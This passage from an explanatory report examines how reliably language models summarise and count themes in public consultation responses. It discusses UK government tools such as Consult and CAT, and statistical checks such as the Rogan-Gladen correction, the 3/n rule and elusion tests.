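A second experiment used medical trials, about seven per summary. DeYoung and colleagues took 139 collections with conflicting results and removed enough trials to reverse the overall finding about whether a treatment had a significant effect. GPT-4's new summaries matched the new finding only 53% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the film review experiment, because the program that interpreted the summaries was unreliable. Even when medical experts wrote the summaries, the program agreed with the statistical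 result only 69% of the time.

DeYoung and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They had each model write several summaries, used another program to estimate the share of positive reviews, and kept the summary whose tone best matched that share. For PRIMERA, a small model designed for summarising several documents, the correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.88. GPT-4 had less room to improve and rose only from 0.90 to 0.92.

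### How well summaries represent minority views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarise real opinions. The researchers collected 300 short opinions on each of ten public questions, such as tariffs and tipping, and had 18 models summarise them. To score the summaries, they trained a small model on ratings from 3,600 people. This model estimates, among other things, how well a summary represents a particular person's opinion.

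The average score rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference. This is some evidence that summaries degrade less than exact counts as a collection grows, but the score doesn't measure whether a summary gets the proportions right.

For two of the questions, the researchers gave the models 1,000 opinions and asked the people who wrote them whether their view differed from that of most Americans. The summaries were worse at representing people who said yes than people who did not. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 on the tariff question and about 0.02 on a question about how AI changes people's lives. A gap of 0.08 equals about 0.6 points on the raters' five-point scale and is about as large as the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

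People can be wrong about how unusual their views are, so the researchers also used a program to find opinions that differed in meaning from the rest. The gaps for these opinions were about 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI, compared with at most 0.002 for randomly chosen groups of the same size. The two methods picked out almost entirely different people. For example, one person who claimed a minority view wrote only that more data was needed to judge the tariffs, while the program picked out someone who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race.

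A good summary can score lower among people with unusual opinions. If one person in 1,000 connects tariffs with race, a good short summary will probably leave that out, and the person will rightly feel that it doesn't represent them. Readers can't tell from a gap in the average score whether a summary left out a view like this or one held by 200 people. The scoring model is also only moderately accurate, with a correlation of about 0.48 between its scores and people's ratings.

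### Government tools that label each response

In January and February 2024, Amazon Web Services tested Llama 2 70B for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's corporate regulator. According to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*, the model's summaries of submissions to a parliamentary inquiry were worse than people's on every criterion. Riotact (2024) reports that the human summaries scored about twice as high and that the reviewers didn't know AI was involved.

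The trial is weak evidence about current systems or large collections. It used a model that is now very old. According to Asia Financial's *Humans defeat AI models in document summary test*, the model and ten of the regulator's staff summarised only five submissions. The task was to find and explain references to the regulator in those few documents, so the trial did not test whether the model could judge the balance of thousands.

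British government tools are much closer to what the official needs. One of them, Consult, developed by the government's Incubator for AI, drafts a list of common themes from all the responses to a question, which staff then edit. A language model marks which themes each response mentions, and software counts the mentions. According to the registration page for *Consult* (2026), demand exceeds capacity and a full rollout across government will follow in 2027.

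*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first use of Consult on a live consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures in Scotland. The consultation received about 2,000 responses. Six government staff reviewed the themes Consult had assigned to each response and corrected them where necessary. They made no changes to 60% of the responses, and the average F1 was 0.76.

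Such an average can hide variation, as the results for one question show. The table covers five of that question's ten themes, which are identified only by letter in the evaluation.

| Theme | Consult's count | Reviewers added | Reviewers removed | Corrected count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 318 | 16 | 84 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 70 | 18 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 35 | 2 | 142 |
| D | 61 | 14 | 13 | 62 |
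| G | 41 | 21 | 5 | 57 |

The reviewers made 27 changes for theme D, but the errors almost cancelled out and the total rose by only one. For themes A and B, most of the errors within each theme went in the same direction. Consult's count was 27% too high for A and 16% too low for B. A summary based on these counts would have named A as the most common concern, when by the reviewers' count B was well ahead.

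A reader who checked a few of the quotations under A would probably find an error, because about a quarter of the responses that Consult assigned there didn't belong. But checking the responses listed under B would not reveal the 70 that Consult left out.

Makinson and colleagues argue that the ranking of themes matters more for policy than the exact counts, and that the differences in counts had little effect on the ranking. On average, themes moved by about one place or less. That average is acceptable for many decisions, but the top theme changed on one question, and one of 16 themes moved five places on another.

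The corrected counts aren't certain either, because only one person reviewed each response. In an earlier evaluation, two reviewers assigned exactly the same themes to only 62% of responses.

### Reviewers who see the tool's answer first

A much larger evaluation, Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), covers a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on health and disability benefits. In all, 125 people checked 87,738 responses to 17 questions. The average F1 was 0.816 between Consult and a reviewer, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. Incubator for AI concludes that Consult performs at least as well as people do.

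The comparison favours Consult because the reviewers started from its answers. Suppose each reviewer independently picks a quarter of the responses and changes Consult's themes for them, and two reviewers never make the same change. Consult would match each reviewer 75% of the time, but two reviewers would match each other only 56% of the time. Consult would look better than a person even if half of the changes were the reviewers' mistakes. The actual figures were 73% between Consult and the reviewers and 65% between reviewers.

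The two figures also come from different stages of the evaluation, and policy staff gave feedback on the themes in between. For responses from an organised campaign, Consult's F1 was about 0.42 to 0.46 at the first stage, slightly below the 0.48 between reviewers. At the second stage it was 0.86. The model is unlikely to have improved that much, so the scores probably depend heavily on the list of themes or on how reviewers interpret it.

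Results from the Independent Water Commission's consultation on the water industry follow the same pattern. The government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult, compared with 0.74 between human reviewers.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) is more informative because it includes a blind test, in which people labelled the responses without seeing the tool's answers. CAT, which uses Google's Gemini models, first reads the responses in batches to find themes. Several model calls read the same responses in different orders, and a further step merges their lists of themes. The models then assign themes to each response by majority vote.

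| | Blind test | Live use, where people edited CAT's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human themes that CAT found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 for assigning themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Some of the difference may arise because the blind test and the live projects used different questions. But people who see a plausible answer first are also likely to accept some labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The blind figures are therefore the safer estimate of how often CAT and an independent person would disagree.

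Even so, where several people had labelled the same responses, CAT generally agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other.

In the blind test, CAT assigned too many themes by the human standard, with 90% recall and 71% precision. If those averages applied to a single theme, its total would be about 27% too high (0.90 ÷ 0.71 = 1.27). Consult tended to assign too few. In the single-review stage of the benefits evaluation, reviewers added 19,047 themes to responses and removed 6,498, so most of Consult's totals were probably too low. The official therefore can't assume that AI tools' totals will always err in the same direction.

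CAT's ranking of themes was usually close to the human one, with an average correlation of 0.86. The correlation fell to 0.51 on one question, because most of its themes were almost equally common and small errors could reorder them.

CAT also gives a 95% confidence interval for the share of responses that mention each theme. The interval shows how much that share might vary with a different but similar group of respondents, but it doesn't account for wrong labels. Suppose 20% of 10,000 responses really mention a theme, and CAT makes errors at the average rate. It would report about 25%, with an interval of less than one percentage point on either side. A reader would probably conclude that the true figure couldn't be 20%.

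### Views missing from the list of themes

A tool that assigns every response to themes from a list can still miss a view that isn't on the list. In the Scottish evaluation, Consult could label a response "Other" if it raised something new. It did so 47 times, while reviewers did so 793 times.

In some of the 793 cases, reviewers used "Other" for a general negative opinion or because they had overlooked a theme already on the list. They also found important new themes, and Consult's output rarely indicated that anything was missing.

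Reviewers later said that most of the themes they had added under "Other" were on Consult's original long list. The tool had found these themes in the responses but dropped them when it combined its results into a shorter list. A summary written from the short list would have left those views out, and readers could not have told from the summary that they were missing.

For the benefits consultation, policy staff worked from the long list, and reviewers chose "None of the above" for only 4.5% of responses. This suggests keeping the long list helps, although the consultations were too different for a firm comparison. The rate was almost the same for people who said they had a disability or health condition (4.41%) and people who said they didn't (4.39%), so the list doesn't seem to have left out one group's views more than the other's.

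A low overall rate is good evidence that the list contains all the common themes, but much weaker evidence that it contains the rare ones. If 20 people in 5,000 raise the same concern and it isn't on the list, they add only 0.4 percentage points to the rate. Incubator for AI also left out every theme below 5% when it measured changes in ranking, so its finding that the rankings were stable doesn't apply to those themes.

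CAT has a separate feature for rare views with high policy relevance, which the Department for Transport calls "golden insights". In live use, reviewers accepted most of them, and recall was 90%. But the blind test covered only main themes, so nobody knows how many rare views CAT would miss that people searching independently would find.

Even for main themes, CAT missed 41 of the 165 identified by people. Only half of the themes it proposed matched one that people had found. The rest may have been real themes that people missed or considered unimportant, or CAT may have made them up. The department didn't distinguish between these cases. It also used a language model to decide which themes matched, so some of the matches may be wrong.

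### Percentages of different groups

A summary can mislead readers about the overall picture even if every label is correct. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses to its consultation and used Consult to help find themes in the written answers. About 96% of the responses came through four campaigns by outside organisations, and only 1,605 through the official website.

The commission found that 19% of answers to one question mentioned nationalisation. The question asked people who had chosen "Other" as their top priority for the water system to explain their choice, and 361 did, so the 19% represents about 69 people. The commission gives the number of answers just above the percentage, but a model summarising its 81-page document could easily write that 19% of respondents wanted nationalisation. A reader who knew only the total number of responses would take that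 to mean more than 9,500 people.

The commission avoided some of these problems by treating different kinds of response separately. It counted multiple-choice answers directly. Policy experts read each of the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities, since these didn't follow the questionnaire. The commission combined campaign answers with the others only when the questions matched, and described the remaining campaign answers in a separate section.

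The official's summary would need similar distinctions. If 900 of the 1,240 opposing comments came from one campaign with a standard letter, "most respondents opposed the rule" would be true. But only 340 of the other 1,100 comments, or 31%, would be opposed, and readers couldn't tell this from a summary that didn't mention the campaign.

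## Checking a count or an absence claim

If a summary cites comment 412 for a hospital's request for more time, the official can check that comment, but no single comment can confirm that 133 comments mention staff shortages or that none mentions insurance.

Reading all 2,000 comments would settle both claims, but it would take about 20 hours. The official can learn a lot from reading a few hundred, or from testing the model on comments for which they already know the right answer.

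### Correcting a count

Suppose 100 of the 2,000 comments mention staff shortages, and a model labels each comment separately. It finds 95 of the 100, a recall of 95%, but also wrongly flags 38 of the other 1,900, or 2%. It reports a total of 133, a third too many, even though it labelled about 98% of the comments correctly.

A recall of 95% is realistic. In *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash found 94% to 100% of the relevant records in five collections of research abstracts. A 2% rate of wrong flags is more optimistic. The researchers had told Gemini to include a record when in doubt, and it kept 12% to 51% of each collection, so its rate was probably much higher.

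If the official knows both error rates, simple algebra recovers the true number, T:

133 = 0.95 × T + 0.02 × (2,000 − T) = 40 + 0.93 × T

So T = (133 − 40) ÷ 0.93 = 100.

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and came from medical screening. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the general version:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

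Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of irrelevant comments that the model correctly leaves unflagged, here 98%. The reported share is 133 ÷ 2,000, or 6.65%. The formula gives a corrected share of 0.0465 ÷ 0.93 = 5%, or 100 relevant comments.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for labels from language models. They show that uncorrected shares are too high for rare things and too low for common ones. The table applies the same error rates to different true counts.

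| True count | Count the model reports | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | every flag is wrong |
| 10 | 49 | nearly five times too high |
| 100 | 133 | 33% too high |
| 571 | 571 | none, because the errors cancel |
| 1,240 | 1,193 | 4% too low |

The last row is the number of comments that oppose the rule. The model's count is 47 too low, but 1,193 is still 60% of the collection, so "most comments oppose the rule" remains true. If both error rates were 10%, the model's count of opposing comments would be about 1,192, still a clear majority, but its count of comments about staff shortages would be 280 instead of 100.

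### Measuring the error rates by hand

In practice the official has to estimate the error rates. One way is to pick 200 comments at random, decide without seeing the model's labels whether each mentions staff shortages, and then compare these decisions with the labels. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) stresses that an estimate of recall is valid only if the people judging relevance work independently of the process they are testing.

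About 10 of the 200 comments will mention staff shortages and about 190 won't. On average, the model will have wrongly flagged about four of the 190, but the number could easily be two or six by chance. If the official's recall estimate is correct, two wrong flags would give a corrected count of about 119, and six would give about 76.

Very small samples can produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended films and products existed in a catalogue. For films, the specificity estimate used only three hand-labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

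Lee and colleagues calculate how many hand-checked items the correction needs. In one of their examples, a model has error rates of 10% and 30%, and a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 items. In a collection of 2,000 comments, 10 points is 200 comments. They suggest starting with about ten relevant and ten irrelevant items, then using the results to decide how many more of each to check. For a rare topic, checking irrelevant items usually matters more. If 100 of the 2,000 comments are relevant, the rate of wrong flags applies to the other 1,900, while recall applies to only 100.

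For staff shortages, the official could also read all 133 flagged comments, which would take less than an hour and a half. That would remove the 38 wrong flags and leave 95 confirmed comments. The only unknown would then be how many of the 1,867 unflagged comments mention staff shortages.

*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a checklist for studies that use language models to screen research literature, recommends reporting the numbers of correct and incorrect inclusions and exclusions. Here, those would be 95 comments correctly flagged, 38 wrongly flagged, 5 missed and 1,862 correctly left out. With all four numbers, a reader could work out that the true count is 100, not 133.

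### When the correction fails

The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J and measures how well the labels separate relevant comments from irrelevant ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a low J magnifies the effect of any mistake in the error rates.

In the staff shortages example, J is 0.93. If the official thinks the model wrongly flags 3% of irrelevant comments when it actually flags 2%, the corrected count is 79 instead of 100. With a much worse model that has a recall of 50% and wrongly flags 20% of irrelevant comments, J is 0.3, and the same one-point mistake would lower the corrected count to 34. If a model flags relevant and irrelevant comments equally often, J is zero and the formula gives no answer.

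Error rates measured on one kind of text may also be wrong for another. Fiedler used Gemma 4 31B to mark two other models' answers to biology questions. Gemma's J was 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. In one biology case, Fiedler found that using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

The official could make the same mistake when comparing how often hospitals and members of the public mention staff shortages. A model may find nearly every mention in the hospitals' long, explicit letters but miss many in the public's one-line comments. To compare the two groups fairly, the official needs a hand-checked sample from each.

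The formula also fails when the model flags very few items. With a 2% rate of wrong flags, we expect about 40 flags even if no comment is relevant, and any fewer gives a negative result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to labels from GPT-5.4, which had a specificity of 96.8%, and set the result to zero whenever the model flagged less than 3.2% of the items. Such a zero isn't evidence that the thing is absent, because it only means there are too few flags to distinguish from mistakes.

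### Finding nothing in a random sample

To check the claim that nobody mentioned insurance, the official could read 300 comments chosen at random. Suppose none of them mentions it. If a share q of all comments did, the chance of such a clean sample would be about

(1 − q)^300

This chance falls to 5% when q is about 1%. So the official can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the comments, or 20 of the 2,000, mention insurance.

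If a sample of n items contains no instances of what is being checked for, the upper limit on their rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule for side effects that did not occur in trials.

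The rule is slightly too cautious here because 300 comments are a sizeable part of the collection. The exact limit is 18 comments. As *Missing data as data* points out, finding nothing is much stronger evidence when the sample covers nearly everything.

A clean sample is weak evidence against a single comment, which has only a 15% chance of being among the 300.

| Comments that mention insurance | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
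| --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 20 | 96% |

If only one of the 2,000 comments mentions insurance, the official would have to read 1,900 to have a 95% chance of finding it. A sample can therefore support the claim that few comments, if any, mention insurance, but not the claim that none do.

Accounting for the difference can remove most of a study's findings. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* reports a search for RNA features that occur in liver tumours but not in normal tissue. When the researchers applied the 3/n rule to the normal samples, the number of features whose absence the data supported fell from 981 to 8. So few samples would probably contain no instances of a rare feature even if it did occur in normal tissue.

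The 3/n rule assumes that the reader recognises every relevant comment. If the official overlooks 12% of them, the limit rises from 20 comments to about 23. If a model flags none of the 2,000 comments, the rule doesn't establish that the true share is below 3/2,000, because the model may have misread the relevant ones.

### Sampling what the model set aside

Lawyers have long had to estimate how much a search missed. In a large lawsuit, each side must hand over the relevant documents, and software helps find them. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the documents the search excluded and estimate how many relevant ones it missed.

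The official could do this for staff shortages by reading 300 of the 1,867 unflagged comments, five of which are relevant.

| Relevant comments in the sample | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 6 | 94% |
| 2 | 12 | 88% |

The sample has a 42% chance of containing none of the five missed comments, which would make a recall of 95% look perfect. Even if the sample contains none, the 3/n rule allows for about 19 missed comments in total, so the official could claim only that recall is probably at least 83%.

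The recall estimate also depends on how many relevant documents the search found. In an example from ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size*, lawyers find 5 relevant documents in a sample of 383, taken from 100,000 that the software set aside. At 95% confidence, between about 400 and 3,000 of those 100,000 documents are relevant. Since the search had found 30,000 relevant documents, its recall is between 91% and 99%. If it had found 1,000, the same sample would put recall between 25% and 71%.

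Researchers now use similar checks on language models, and the results are easy to misread. For *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on software testing, a model kept 178 of 2,245 records. Two people checked all 178 and a sample of 207 from the 2,067 it had excluded. They judged 114 of the kept records relevant and found one relevant record in the sample. The review reports a recall of 99.1%, which covers only the records they checked.

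That figure includes only the one miss they saw. They had read a tenth of the excluded records, so the best estimate is about ten misses and a recall of about 92%. Because this estimate is based on a single miss, the true recall could be below 70%.

In legal practice, the elusion test can overestimate recall, which is a worse problem. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, compared the test with a fuller check by an independent reviewer. They used five categories of document from a real Irish case in which barristers reviewed documents with the help of software. Estimated recall was 40% to 94% with the elusion test and 24% to 69% with the fuller check. The overestimates ranged from 16 to 36 percentage points.

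An elusion test samples only the documents that nobody read, so it assumes the reviewers were right about everything they did read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an example in which reviewers accept 250,000 documents, reject 750,000, and leave another 4 million unread. A sample of the unread documents puts recall at 76%. Samples from all three groups show that about 300,000 of the rejected documents were relevant, and the recall estimate falls to 37%. The same article describes US court orders from 2024 and 2025 that required this fuller sampling.

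In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave compared a language model with a team of 24 people who used older software, on 45,004 documents about opioids. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the team's elusion test gave a recall of 100%. An expert's blind review of 1,000 documents from the whole collection put the team's recall at 64% and the model's at 88%.

After seeing the model's reasoning, the expert reclassified ten documents as relevant, which suggests that the expert's blind review had also missed at least 10 of 83. Cameron objects that nobody checked whether the expert was right to reclassify them or was merely swayed by the model's reasoning.

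The official can avoid the main flaw by sampling from all the comments left out of the count, whether a keyword filter, the model or a colleague excluded them, and by checking the flagged comments too.

### Planting known comments

When a model flags nothing, there may be no defects or the check may be faulty, and the result gives no way to estimate how many defects it missed. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but people found 23 defects in them. The Rogan-Gladen formula can't recover the true defect rate from zero flags. The model's notes had often mentioned such problems, but the system didn't use those notes and reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

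The official can tell them apart by planting comments. Suppose the official adds 50 invented comments about insurance and the model flags 48. Its recall on the planted comments is 96%. The official then removes the planted comments before counting.

This could support a claim of absence much better than a random sample can. A model with 96% recall would miss a lone comment about insurance 4% of the time, while a random sample of 300 would miss it 85% of the time. The official would still have to read the comments the model flagged, but with a 2% false-positive rate, there would be only about 40.

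However, planted comments may be easier to recognise than real ones. If all 50 use the word "insurance", they don't test whether the model recognises a complaint about deductibles. Lee and colleagues show that known examples can come from a different mix of texts if the model's errors depend only on whether a comment is relevant, but here the errors also depend on the wording. A model could find 96% of the planted comments but only 60% of those that refer to insurance indirectly. If the only relevant comment were indirect, the model would miss it 40% of the time.

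Needle tests are also planted checks and have the same weakness. Real comments about insurance from an earlier consultation would make a better test than invented ones, especially if some are indirect. If the model reads the whole collection in one pass, the official should plant one comment at a time, because a topic that comes up 50 times is hard to overlook.

### Keyword search beside the model

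A search for "insurance", "insurer", "premium" and "deductible" takes seconds and can disprove a claim of absence by finding one real mention that the model missed. Lawyers use searches in the same way. Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026) cites an American case, Deal Genius v. O2Cool, in which running an extra search term on the set-aside documents cast doubt on an elusion test.

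A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds something. O'Halloran and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which experienced searchers kept going until they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but they had actually found 20%.

The official can also use a search to estimate the model's recall. Suppose a search for words such as "understaffed" finds 60 comments that mention staff shortages, and the model flagged 57 of them. That suggests a recall of 95%. But the estimate is reliable only if the model does equally well on comments that mention shortages without using those words. If the model found 59 of the 60 comments with the words and only 21 of the 40 without them, the estimate would be 98% when the true recall was 80%, because the search would also have missed 19 of the 20 comments the model missed.

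### Repeated runs and shared errors

Running the model three times and taking a majority vote on each comment works very well if each run makes different mistakes. The table uses the staff shortages example, with 95% recall and 2% wrong flags in every run.

| Method | Relevant comments found | Wrong flags | Reported count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run | 95 | 38 | 133 |
| Majority of three runs, independent errors | 99 | 2 | 101 |
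| Flagged in any of three runs, independent errors | 100 | 112 | 212 |
| Majority of three runs, identical errors | 95 | 38 | 133 |

In the last row, all three runs agree completely, but the count is still a third too high. Real runs fall somewhere in between, and the official can't tell where from their agreement.

An extra run can find something that all the earlier ones missed. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), researchers screened about 1,100 records in four ways, and all four excluded the same 209. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of these. Eleven were clearly irrelevant, but the other two might have belonged in the review and deserved a full reading.

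Using models from different companies helps less than we might hope. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time but made independent errors, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

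*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share errors, so using better models may not make their mistakes more independent. A model's confidence isn't a reliable guide to whether it is right either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both usually gave it consistently across repeated runs. The sample is small, and some of the questions may have been flawed.

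These were multiple-choice tests, so they don't measure how often models would misjudge the same comments. Shared errors matter with a yes-or-no label because two models that are both wrong about a comment always give the same answer. Such errors seem likely for comments that are indirect, sarcastic or ambiguous.

The official can use disagreement between runs to decide which comments to read first, but also needs to read a random sample of the comments on which every run agreed, since that is where shared errors are. Using another model to check this sample could hide those errors. If it misses the same indirect comments as the first model, it will confirm nearly all the first model's labels, the estimated recall will be close to 100%, and the Rogan-Gladen formula will leave the missed comments out of the count.
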